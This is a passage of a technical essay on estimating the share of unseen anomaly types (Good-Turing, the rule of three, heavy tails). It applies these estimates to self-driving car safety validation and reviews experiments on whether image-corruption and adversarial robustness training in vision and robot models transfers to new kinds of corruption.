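and the right-hand side is exactly the expected probability that the next anomaly is new after $n-1$ anomalies. In a log of 400, the difference between $n-1$ and $n$ is negligible.

The argument requires the anomalies to be independent draws from one fixed source, but the entries in real logs are often not independent. If a single dust storm produced 50 of the 400 entries, dust looks like a common type although the operator has met only one storm. Counting the storm as one entry leaves 351 entries and 61 types seen once, which raises the estimate to 17.4 percent.

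Small logs make the estimate unstable. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. The answers have six different meanings, three of which occur once, so the estimate is 20 percent, close to the example's assumed true value of 21 percent. But a fourth meaning seen once among the 15 answers would have raised the estimate by almost 7 percentage points. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls the estimate towards 50 percent when types seen once dominate the sample.

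In a log of 400 anomalies, one such type moves the estimate by only 0.25 percentage points, but the true unseen share also varies by chance. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a theorem that the probability of this share exceeding its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\varepsilon^2 n}$, where $n$ is the number of anomalies in the log. With 400 anomalies, the share has at most a 5 percent chance of being more than 8.7 percentage points above its expected value.

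A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts the number of new types in the next $tn$ anomalies as $t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$, where $f_2$ types have appeared twice, $f_3$ three times, and so on. If 25 types in the log appear twice and 14 appear three times, the next 40 anomalies should include about 5.8 new types. The formula can become unstable when $t$ exceeds 1, so a forecast should cover no more than about as many new anomalies as the log already contains.

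### How a heavy tail slows progress

If there were only 100 equally common types of anomaly, the unseen share after $n$ anomalies would be $0.99^n$ on average, which is under 2 percent after 400 anomalies and about 0.03 percent after 800. The unseen share falls far more slowly in a heavy-tailed distribution, where many types are individually rare but common when taken together.

Suppose that the $k$-th most common type has a frequency of about $c/k^2$. Among $n$ anomalies it should appear about $nc/k^2$ times. The log probably contains it if that number is above one, which means that $k$ is below $\sqrt{cn}$. The remaining types have a combined frequency of about

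$$\sum_{k>\sqrt{cn}} \frac{c}{k^2} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{cn}} = \sqrt{\frac{c}{n}}.$$

The unseen share therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times the data. If the rare types in the example follow this pattern, the share falls from 15 percent at 400 anomalies to 7.5 percent at 1,600, 3.75 percent at 6,400 and 1 percent at 90,000. With an even heavier tail, in which frequency falls as $1/k^{1.25}$, halving the unseen share takes 32 times the data.

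The Good-Turing estimate works well for tails of this kind. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) cites a proof that its relative error shrinks to zero as the sample grows if the frequencies follow a power law such as $1/k^2$. For some other distributions it does not, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that no estimator succeeds for every distribution. Any estimate therefore requires some assumption about the unseen part of the distribution, as with the no-free-lunch theorems.

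### The rule of three

A simpler calculation gives an upper bound on the rate of an event that has not happened yet. If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$, which drops to 5 percent when $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on $p$ is therefore close to $3/n$. A classifier that labels 1,000 random foggy images correctly could still be wrong on 0.3 percent of such images.

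Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover

$$\frac{3}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. This is the best case. If deaths do occur, measuring a rate of that size to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers takes 11 billion, if the test is to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale.

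Robotaxis have since covered distances of this order. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page lists a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. But the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which a software update can change. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can repeat such distances for every new vehicle or update.

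By the same rule, if a type that the operator named in advance is missing from the log of 400, it probably makes up less than 3/400, or 0.75 percent, of anomalies. The unseen types together make up about 15 percent, so if each is below 0.75 percent, there must be more than 20 of them.

### Fixing surprises one at a time

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, doubts that developers can make these cars safe by correcting each failure after it occurs. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV* (2018), an early summary of his argument, calls this a "drive/fail/fix" process. Each rare event is probably absent from the training data, but there are so many that their combined risk is substantial. Fixing one removes only a tiny part of that risk.

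In the $1/k^2$ example, each fix removes fewer anomalies as more types are discovered. If unseen types make up a share $M$ of anomalies after $n$ have been observed, the next anomaly belongs to a new type with probability $M$ and lowers the unseen share by $M/(2n)$ on average. A newly discovered type therefore has an average frequency of $1/(2n)$. Fixing a type discovered around the 400th anomaly removes about 0.125% of all anomalies. Around the 6,400th, a fix removes about 0.008%, so the same improvement takes 16 times as many fixes.

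An anomaly can be a new combination of familiar objects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a pedestrian who rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker who holds a stop sign on a loose pole. A car should drive on once the pedestrian has crossed, but it should wait for the worker to turn the sign. Any reasonable training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may lack the combination. Koopman adds that retraining does not always fix a known problem, and considers it unlikely that anyone will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future.

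A participant in the forum discussion *What's Hard About Long Tails?* objected that possible failures can be numerous without being likely, so engineers might still build a better-than-human driver by fixing one group of similar failures at a time. The objection has some force, because under a $1/k^2$ tail the unseen share does approach zero, though slowly, and an unfamiliar anomaly does harm only if the system mishandles it. Koopman agrees that nobody has to catch every rare event as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. The disagreement is therefore about how heavy the tail is, how often systems mishandle the anomalies in it, and how bad the consequences are.

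### Estimates of unknown hazards in driving

ISO 21448, an international standard for driver assistance and automated driving, covers harm that can occur even when no component has broken down. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Manufacturers have to judge whether the chance of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario is small enough.

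Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, examine how the standard turns an accepted rate $A$ of harmful events into a test distance. In its example, an emergency braking system must not brake without cause too often. If no such event occurs, the required distance is

$$\tau = -\frac{\ln \alpha}{A},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of passing a system that is not good enough. With $\alpha$ at 5 percent, this is the rule of three. It assumes independent events at a constant rate, and the manufacturer must also argue that the test routes cover known and unknown hazards sufficiently. If an event occurs before the end, the manufacturer cannot simply extend the test, because extensions give an unsafe system further chances to pass.

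Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways of shortening the test. They found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all ten, and none could fully replace road testing. One approach measures how often a trigger occurs and, separately, how often the system fails when it does. This can save a great deal of driving if the trigger is common, but testers must already know the trigger, so the approach offers little help with unknown types of anomaly.

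Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, treat the search for missing scenarios as a coupon collector's problem, the problem of calculating how many packets a collector must buy to get every coupon at least once. They use machine learning to group highway scenarios into categories, then add an imaginary category that nobody has observed and give it a probability $p_{\text{new}}$. They use a simulation to estimate how much data it takes to see every category with a chosen degree of certainty. For 95 percent certainty of seeing the imaginary category, it takes about $3/p_{\text{new}}$ scenarios, which is 3,000 if its probability is 0.1 percent and 30,000 if it is 0.01 percent. The method calculates how much data would reveal a missing category of a given frequency, but the analyst has to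 supply that frequency.

### Types that appear after the log ends

All these estimates assume that the source of anomalies doesn't change. In the Good-Turing argument, the next anomaly is interchangeable with one taken at random from the log. That is no longer true once new types of anomaly arise after the operator has collected the log. These types can't affect the number of types seen once in the log, so the estimate leaves them out.

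Suppose the operator collected the 400 anomalies in one year and then stopped. Each year after that, ten new types come into existence, each responsible for 0.5 percent of anomalies, while the older types shrink in proportion. After one year the new types account for 5 percent of anomalies. Of the other 95 percent, 15 percent are still of types that existed but never entered the log. The total unseen share is

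$$5\% + 0.95\times 15\% = 19.25\%.$$

After three years it is 27.75 percent, but the old log still gives 15 percent.

Continued logging reduces the unseen share but cannot bring it to zero while new types keep appearing. Suppose the operator logs 400 anomalies a year, the developer fixes each type as soon as it is logged, and each year ten new types appear and ten old ones die out. In the long run, ten of the 400 anomalies logged each year, or 2.5 percent, are the first of their type. This share does not depend on how common each new type is, provided that nearly all of them eventually enter the log. A fleet that logs 4,000 anomalies a year lowers the share to 0.25 percent but still encounters ten new types a year.

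An operator can count the anomaly types it discovers for the first time each year. With a fixed source and the $1/k^2$ tail, that count should fall from about 50 in the second year to about 19 in the eleventh. If it levels off instead, new types are probably still coming into existence. The level indicates how fast they arrived in the past, but that rate could change when a new technology, such as lidar, comes into wide use.

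*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) calls complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of a system "ontological uncertainty" and concludes that automated driving in an open environment can never disregard it. The Good-Turing estimate quantifies one part of this ignorance, the anomaly types that already exist but have not yet been logged.

### What counts as one type

The 15 percent estimate also depends on how the operator sorted the log. A ladder, a mattress and a lost exhaust pipe on the road could be three types or one type called "debris". The estimate would be zero if the operator put all 400 anomalies into a single type, because no type would appear exactly once, and 100 percent if every anomaly were its own type.

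The number of types grows quickly as descriptions become more detailed. Schallau and colleagues describe driving scenarios by features such as a left turn, oncoming traffic or a crossing pedestrian. Three independent yes-or-no features give $2^3 = 8$ types, and 20 give more than a million. A coarse description can make a collection look complete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reports 100 percent coverage under certain conditions for more than 200,000 highway scenarios in ten categories, but leaves the completeness of the driving data to future research.

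Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured the effect on data from body-worn motion sensors by estimating how much of a system's use falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Defining a state by activity alone gave 14 states, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. The estimated share of poorly covered use rose with each refinement, although the data stayed the same. In these experiments, they took each state's share of the sample as its probability. States with no examples were therefore given a probability of zero, so the results probably understate the share of poorly covered use.

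For robustness training, the most useful definition would put two anomalies in the same type if training on one also protects the system against the other. Ladders and mattresses would then be one type for a system that learns to avoid any solid object, but two types for a system that learns their shapes separately. The operator cannot identify the types from the log, because they depend on what the system has learned. Identifying them requires training a system on some anomalies and testing it on others.

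## Experiments that train on some image corruptions and test on others

To find out whether training on one anomaly protects a system against another, an experimenter can leave a corruption $u$ out of training and then measure the error rate on it. Two other networks serve for comparison: an ordinary one without robustness training, and a specialist that trained on $u$ itself. If their error rates on $u$ are $R_u^{\text{ord}}$ and $R_u^{\text{spec}}$, the share of the possible improvement that carries over from other corruptions is

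$$T = \frac{R_u^{\text{ord}} - R_u}{R_u^{\text{ord}} - R_u^{\text{spec}}}.$$

If the ordinary network is wrong on 60 percent of images with the new corruption, the specialist on 20 percent and the network under test on 50 percent, $T$ is 25 percent. A negative value means robustness training made the system worse on $u$. Most of the basic experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks much smaller than today's, but recent work on driving and robots uses the same design.

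### Two noises that look alike

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50, a common image network, to sort photographs into 16 classes such as dog, car and chair. In the first experiment, each network trained on images with a single distortion, such as blur, low contrast or rotation. Each network clearly outperformed people who saw each image for a fifth of a second when tested on the distortion it had trained on. On other distortions, the training improved performance slightly in a few cases and reduced it in others.

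The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much the same to a person. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. A network trained on either kind did little better than guessing on images with the other.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. When Geirhos and colleagues combined uniform noise with one other distortion in training, accuracy rose on a few unseen distortions, but these networks had also trained for twice as long, which may explain most of the gain. Two other networks, trained on every condition except one of the noises, reached high accuracy on all eight training conditions but only 11 to 14 percent on the omitted noise. A specialist reached more than 70 percent on that noise. Since ordinary networks were close to guessing on it, $T$ was at most about 12 percent.

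People recognised objects under many distortions they had probably never seen, which means that much better transfer is possible in principle. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that training on distortions may not be enough to achieve it, and that nobody can train on every distortion because the number of possible distortions is unlimited.

### ImageNet-C and the return of noise training

The ImageNet-C test set, published in 2019, gave researchers a common way to measure such transfer. It applies 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, so each photograph appears in 75 versions. The corruptions fall into four categories: noise, blur, weather (such as snow and fog) and digital effects (such as JPEG compression).

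Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, reported a result that seemed to contradict the one from 2018. They took a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ordinary photographs and trained it further, with Gaussian noise on half of the images. Gaussian noise adds to each pixel a random number from a bell curve, whose width $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. On the 12 corruptions in ImageNet-C that are not noise, accuracy rose from 42.3 to 47.1 percent. Accuracy on undamaged photographs hardly changed, falling from 76.1 to 75.9 percent. (The average over all 15 corruptions rose further, from 39.2 to 49.4 percent, but that figure includes the Gaussian noise used in training.)

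The strength of the noise mattered a great deal. The best $\sigma$ was about 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Training on a mixture of the five weaker strengths that ImageNet-C uses for its own Gaussian noise gave only 45.2 percent on the corruptions other than noise. Rusak and colleagues found the best strength by comparing scores on ImageNet-C itself, so the blurred and snowy test images influenced the choice of method even though they were absent from training. Developers cannot tune a method this way for an anomaly that has yet to appear.

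They also trained a second network to generate whatever noise misled the classifier most, and trained the classifier against it. Accuracy on the corruptions other than noise reached 47.7 percent. In another version, the generator could make neighbouring pixels vary together. This produced small clumps that looked a little like snowflakes, and the classifier did better on snow.

Several differences may explain why noise training helped in 2020 and not in 2018. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used far stronger distortions. The mixture of clean and noisy images may also matter. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that a network trained only on noisy images can adapt to one strength of noise and then do worse on both weaker and stronger noise. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of the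 test with smaller photographs, such a network scored 80.5 percent. When half of each batch was clean images, noise training reached 85.0 percent, compared with 74.6 percent for ordinary training. Adaptation to one strength cannot be the whole explanation, because Geirhos and colleagues varied the strength of their noise during training.

The two studies also measured different things. One tested transfer between two strong noises at a single level of difficulty, while the other averaged results over mild and severe versions of 12 corruptions. A gain of 4.8 percentage points on that average is useful, but the network still misclassified more than half of the images.

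A network can also fail on a type of corruption it was trained on if the strength is unfamiliar. *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) reports that, for a given level of corruption in the test images, accuracy is highest when the training images have about the same level. A network trained on light fog may therefore perform poorly in dense fog.

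Adversarial training similarly depends on its settings. Rusak and colleagues found that a published adversarially trained network was 32.0 percent accurate on corruptions other than noise, about 10 points below an ordinary network. Kireev and colleagues suspected that such networks had trained against attacks that were too large. When they limited the change to each pixel to 1/255 of its range, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 82.7 percent, compared with about 75 percent for ordinary training. With the usual limit of 8/255, it was 73.8 percent. The benefit was much smaller on larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where the best version of adversarial training raised accuracy from 47.5 to 48.4 percent.

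### Measuring how similar two corruptions are

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) suggests that training on altered images helps with a new corruption when the two look alike. Networks trained on photographs overlaid with shifted copies of themselves became better at recognising images with motion blur, although their training had included none. Training on colour changes gave no such gain. Overlapping copies look like blur, so the networks had in effect trained on it.

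To test this idea in general, Mintun and colleagues measured how similar a training alteration is to a test corruption. They called this measure the minimal sample distance and calculated it in four steps.

1. Train a network on ordinary images and use the values in its last hidden layer, the layer before the one that picks a label. This turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers $\hat f(x)$.
2. For each alteration $t$, find how much it changes those numbers on average over 100 images: $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)]$. An alteration is now a point in a space, and alterations with similar effects on the network lie close together.
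3. Draw 100 random examples of the test corruption, such as motion blurs in different directions, and average their points to get a centre $\bar f_c$.
4. Draw 100,000 alterations $a$ from the training method and take the distance from the centre to the nearest one:

$$d = \min_a \lVert f(a) - \bar f_c \rVert .$$

Suppose the space has only two dimensions, a corruption has its centre at $(4, 0)$, and a training method produces alterations at $(-4, 0)$, $(0, 4)$, $(0, -4)$ and $(3, 0)$. The average alteration lies at $(-0.25, 0)$, which is 4.25 away from the corruption. But the minimal sample distance is only 1, because the nearest alteration is at $(3, 0)$.

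The nearest alteration matters because a network can learn from rare examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise (also called salt-and-pepper noise), then tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low unless the share of noisy images in training was almost zero. The distance between averages grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the error poorly.

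They then trained networks with 512 methods, one for each possible combination of nine simple edits, five geometric and four involving colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 means the two orderings match perfectly). Brightness was one of the exceptions. The measure is reliable enough to show that resemblance matters, but not to certify a system.

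### A second test with dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains good scores on ImageNet-C, the same networks should do worse on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and selected the 10 furthest from ImageNet-C. Because they were comparing one corruption with another, they used the distance between averages instead of the minimal sample distance. They also adjusted the severities until an ordinary network had about the same error rate on both sets, 58.1 percent on ImageNet-C and 57.7 percent on the new set. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at any robust network's performance.

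The table gives results for several training methods. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image. AutoAugment and AugMix combine simple edits such as shifts and colour changes. DeepAugment passes photographs through an image-processing network while randomly disturbing the network's internal values. Adversarial noise training is Rusak and colleagues' method, which uses the second network. The last column compares each method's improvement over ordinary training on one set with its improvement on the other.

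| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Adversarial noise training | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

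Patch Gaussian and AugMix looked equally good on ImageNet-C. On dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all its advantage over ordinary training, whereas AugMix kept more than half. DeepAugment with AugMix lost 7.3 points, as many as Patch Gaussian, but it had started with a much larger lead and remained the best method in the table. (The networks for adversarial noise training and both versions of DeepAugment came from other groups with different training settings, so their comparison with ordinary training is less exact.)

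Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than data augmentation. Two did slightly worse on the new set and three did better, so the new set was not simply harder for all capable networks.

Averages also hide large differences between corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on one regular wave pattern from 79.0 to 48.0 percent, but its error on "sparkles" was 32.9 percent, compared with 32.4 percent for ordinary training. Robustness training sometimes did clear harm. In a version of the experiment that used CIFAR-10 photographs, one new corruption imitated chromatic aberration, a lens fault that puts coloured fringes around objects. Ordinary networks misclassified 42.9 percent of these images, and networks trained with Patch Gaussian misclassified 59.5 percent. These figures are averages over ten training runs, so the difference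 is unlikely to be due to chance. Patch Gaussian therefore raised $R_u$ by 16.6 points here, although it lowered the average error on CIFAR-10-C from 27.0 to 17.0 percent.

The results of the three studies are consistent with each other if transfer to a new corruption depends mainly on whether training included something that affects the network in a similar way. People can't reliably judge this similarity by eye. Uniform and salt-and-pepper noise look alike, but in the 2018 study training on one did not help with the other. Training did transfer between shifted copies and motion blur, even though they are produced by different procedures. The distance measure is also unreliable. It placed one of the new noises far from ImageNet-C, yet every method in the table substantially reduced the error on that noise.

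This explanation also gives developers a reason to train on a wide range of alterations, because a broad collection is more likely to include something close to a future corruption. Mintun and colleagues found that adding many dissimilar alterations to training did little harm as long as one similar to the test corruption was also present. However, developers can calculate the distance between their training alterations and a corruption only if someone can already simulate that corruption.

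Mintun and colleagues compare the problem to ordinary machine learning, with alterations in place of training images and corruptions in place of test images. Seen this way, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and researchers who repeatedly adjust their methods to improve the score can overfit to them. A separate set of dissimilar corruptions would reveal this. Some recent work still uses close relatives instead. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains its "teacher" networks on the 15 standard corruptions and tests the "students" on four extra ones from ImageNet-C, one from each category. Speckle noise, for instance, is in the test, while Gaussian, shot and impulse noise are in the training. A good score on these four would say little about corruptions outside the four categories. (Models trained on web images may have met even the standard corruptions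 before, a problem that the newer LAION-C test set addresses.)

### From artificial damage to real photographs

Software generated all the corruptions discussed so far. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether robustness to these corruptions carries over to differences between real, unaltered photographs. They evaluated 204 networks under 213 conditions.

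A network that is better at everything will usually also do better after a distribution shift, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from general accuracy. They took 78 networks without robustness training and plotted accuracy on the shifted images against accuracy on the standard test. The points lay close to a smooth curve $\beta$, which gives the accuracy to expect after the shift from a network with a given standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

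$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose ordinary networks with 80 percent accuracy on standard images usually score 70 percent on shifted images, and those with 90 percent usually score 82. A network that scores 80 percent on standard images and 75 on shifted ones has an effective robustness of 5 points. A network that scores 90 and 76 has an effective robustness of −6 points, although it is slightly more accurate than the first network on the shifted images.

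One of the natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that researchers collected by repeating the procedure for the original ImageNet test. Among networks with robustness training or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to artificial corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. A correlation of 0.24 means that a straight-line prediction from one measure accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the main exception to the lack of robustness to natural shifts, but it helped only some networks.

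Networks with high effective robustness can also have low accuracy after a shift. On sets of nearly identical video frames, networks with adversarial training beat their expected accuracy by an average of 6.7 points. But they had lost so much general accuracy that they scored an average of 8.5 points lower than comparable networks without adversarial training. A developer therefore needs to know both whether a network beats its expected accuracy and whether the training raised its accuracy after the shift.

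Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed the conclusion that robustness training rarely helps with natural shifts. They collected 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 with ordinary training misclassified 63.9 percent of them, and one trained with DeepAugment and AugMix misclassified 53.2 percent. They also gathered 1,000 photographs that were already blurry when uploaded, and found that every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. The blur result is direct evidence that training on simulated alterations can protect against real image damage.

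The same study found hardly any benefit on a different shift. Networks learned to classify shopfronts in street images from the United States, Mexico and Canada. On new images from those countries, an ordinary network erred 27.2 percent of the time. On images from France, where the buildings and shop designs looked different, it erred 56.7 percent of the time. Across four kinds of data augmentation, the error on the French images ranged from 55.4 to 59.3 percent.

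The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Taori and colleagues also analysed the renditions and found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on them. The groups disagree about how much to conclude from particular shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the augmentation helped with renditions because it distorts texture, which makes the network rely less on texture to recognise objects. Such training has little to correct in ImageNetV2, which consists of ordinary photographs, and the change to French architecture is not a change in texture. Mintun and colleagues suggest that results on artificial and natural corruptions predict each other when the corruptions are similar, and that the two groups had used different pairs. That would explain both sets of results, but nobody had tested it when they proposed it.

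### Transfer between types of attack

Attacks make the same experiment stricter, because a program searches for the most harmful example of each type. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks against eight types of attack and introduced a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. The benchmark is meant for networks that may have been trained against two standard attacks, and it tests them on six others. Of the standard attacks, $L_\infty$ limits the change to any single pixel, while $L_2$ limits the total size of the change across the image, so it can alter a few pixels more strongly. The six test attacks include stretching the image, adding snow or fog in the worst possible pattern, and disturbing the values that JPEG compression stores.

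The score for each attack $A$ compares the network with specialists:

$$\text{score}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the network at strength } k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of the best specialist at strength } k}.$$

A score of 100 means that the network withstands the attack as well as networks trained against it. Without adversarial training, the average score over the six attacks was 14.0. Training against $L_2$ raised it to 50.7, so a large part of the protection carried over. The training helped even against attacks as different from $L_2$ as stretching and snow, but not against fog. It also lowered accuracy on undamaged images from 86.7 to 76.8 percent.

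Training against stronger versions of a known attack could reduce protection against other attacks. When Kang and colleagues raised the image change allowed in $L_\infty$ training from 4 to 32, the score against $L_\infty$ rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average score against the six unforeseen attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone testing only against the known attack would have chosen the network with less protection against new ones.

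Adding a second known attack made little difference. Networks trained against both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ averaged 50.9, only 0.2 points above the best result for $L_2$ alone, and training them took twice as much computation. AugMix, which involves no attacks, raised the score of another ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2. Kang and colleagues thus found that robustness transferred considerably to other attacks but a large gap remained, since networks trained against a particular attack often scored above 90 against it.

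### Driving and robot perception in 2025 and 2026

Navigating a street or moving a robot arm is harder than classifying photographs. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 robot perception competition with 143 registered teams. In one of the competition's five tracks, models answered questions about driving scenes from camera images with blur, blocked views or bad weather. The winning team scored 61.0 percent overall, against 43.5 percent for the organisers' baseline model. Several leading teams trained on corrupted images, so this improvement is not a clean measure of transfer to unknown types of corruption.

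In another track, which came closer to the design described above, detectors had to find objects in lidar scans from sensor positions not included in their training, without retraining. The best entry reached an average precision of 0.784 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.605 for the organisers' detector. This is good evidence that careful training can prepare a detector for new positions of the same kind of sensor.

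Looking across the tracks, Kong and colleagues observe that distribution shifts often occur together in practice, such as a new viewpoint and a degraded sensor. They call stable performance under such combinations a major open challenge. This was the organisers' judgement and not a measured result, since the competition largely tested different sources of shift in separate tracks. They recommend that future competitions test combinations directly.

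*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) tests models that take in text, images and sound, and compares their accuracy under joint corruption with what it would be if the separate losses simply added up. For example, a model might score 80 percent on clean inputs, losing 10 points when the image is corrupted and 15 when the sound is. If the losses added up, it would score 55 percent with both corrupted. A score of 45 percent would mean an interaction of −10 points, with the two corruptions making each other worse, while a score of 60 percent would mean that their effects overlap. The study found that the losses do not simply add up, so testing corruptions one at a time cannot establish how accurate a model will be under several at once. This finding may not hold for pairs of camera faults in driving.

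The number of tests grows quickly when corruptions are combined. *DRIVE-C* has 12 types of corruption at five severities, or 60 single conditions. Testing pairs of types would add 1,650 conditions, because there are 66 possible pairs and 25 combinations of severities for each. *Instant Video Models* (2025) points out that training a single module for a combination of corruptions requires knowing all of them in advance. The paper explores training a separate module for each corruption and joining the modules afterwards without further training. Each module steadies the network by blending the network's current internal values with those from the previous video frame. Joining modules could help with new combinations of known corruptions, but each corruption in the combination still needs its own trained module.

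Other recent studies leave whole types of disturbance out of training. *RESBev* (2026) concerns driving systems that turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. Its training includes fog, extra brightness, lost frames and two adversarial attacks, and its test adds snow, darkness, noise, a crashed camera and a third adversarial attack. Most of the new corruptions clearly resemble ones used in training. Snow and fog are both weather, and a crashed camera and a lost frame both remove images. Success on this test would be evidence of transfer to related types, which one should expect from the argument of Mintun and colleagues.

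Robot arms face a wider range of changes. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It varies seven factors, including lighting, background, camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Performance fell significantly, most of all when the viewpoint or starting position changed. Models with more diverse training were generally more robust, but they also differed in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. *DIVA* (2026) follows the benchmark's official procedure, in which a model trains only on standard demonstrations, not the altered versions.

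*OXE-AugE* (2025) tested diversity in a more controlled way by adding training images altered to show other robots. The researchers left one robot out of training, then ran 100 trials per task on it. Models that had seen only the original robot performed poorly. Adding one other robot helped moderately in some cases, and adding all the remaining ones raised success substantially on each of the four robots tested. Success also rose under visual disturbances. Varied training therefore did transfer to an unseen robot here, after the model had seen the other robots in the same family.

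*StableVLA* (2026) proposes changing the architecture of robot models rather than training them on more altered data, arguing that augmentation often leads a model to memorise particular noise patterns and generalise poorly to unseen corruptions. The experiments above support this claim for some methods, such as Patch Gaussian, but not for all.

### From test scores to errors in use

Controlled experiments can establish cause and effect. Mintun and colleagues gave many of their networks the same architecture, photographs and labels, and changed only the image alterations used in training. When the error on chromatic aberration rises by an average of 16.6 points over ten runs, those alterations must be responsible. A record of failures on the road could hardly support such a firm conclusion, because weather, traffic and software all change at once.

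The experiments do not show how often each corruption occurs in use. If a share $w_u$ of the anomalies that a system meets are of type $u$, the average reduction in error from robustness training is

$$G = \sum_u w_u\,(R_u^{\text{ord}} - R_u).$$

A benchmark provides the differences in brackets, but its designers choose the weights. ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruptions equally. The overall score in LIBERO-Plus weights each factor by its number of test tasks, so sensor noise, with 1,601 tasks, counts 1.4 times as much as lighting, with 1,142.

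The weight given to each type of corruption can decide whether a method looks valuable. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on the wave pattern by 31 points and raised it on sparkles by 0.5. If 90 percent of a camera's anomalies resembled the wave pattern and 10 percent resembled sparkles, the average error would fall by about 28 points. With the proportions reversed, it would fall by less than 3. An operator can estimate weights for the types already in a log, but for a type that appears later, the operator knows neither the weight nor how much the method would change the error. These experiments also kept the networks fixed during testing, so they don't show how much a system could gain from test-time adaptation once the new type arrives.

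## Experiments with models trained on web-scale data

The experiments on image corruptions mostly used networks trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs or on smaller collections. Many newer vision models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of internet images, so few types of anomaly may be unknown to them. This is a serious objection to the limits described so far. In the earlier example, cutting the share of unknown inputs from 10 percent to 0.1 percent would lower the worst-case error from 13.6 percent to about 4.1 percent.

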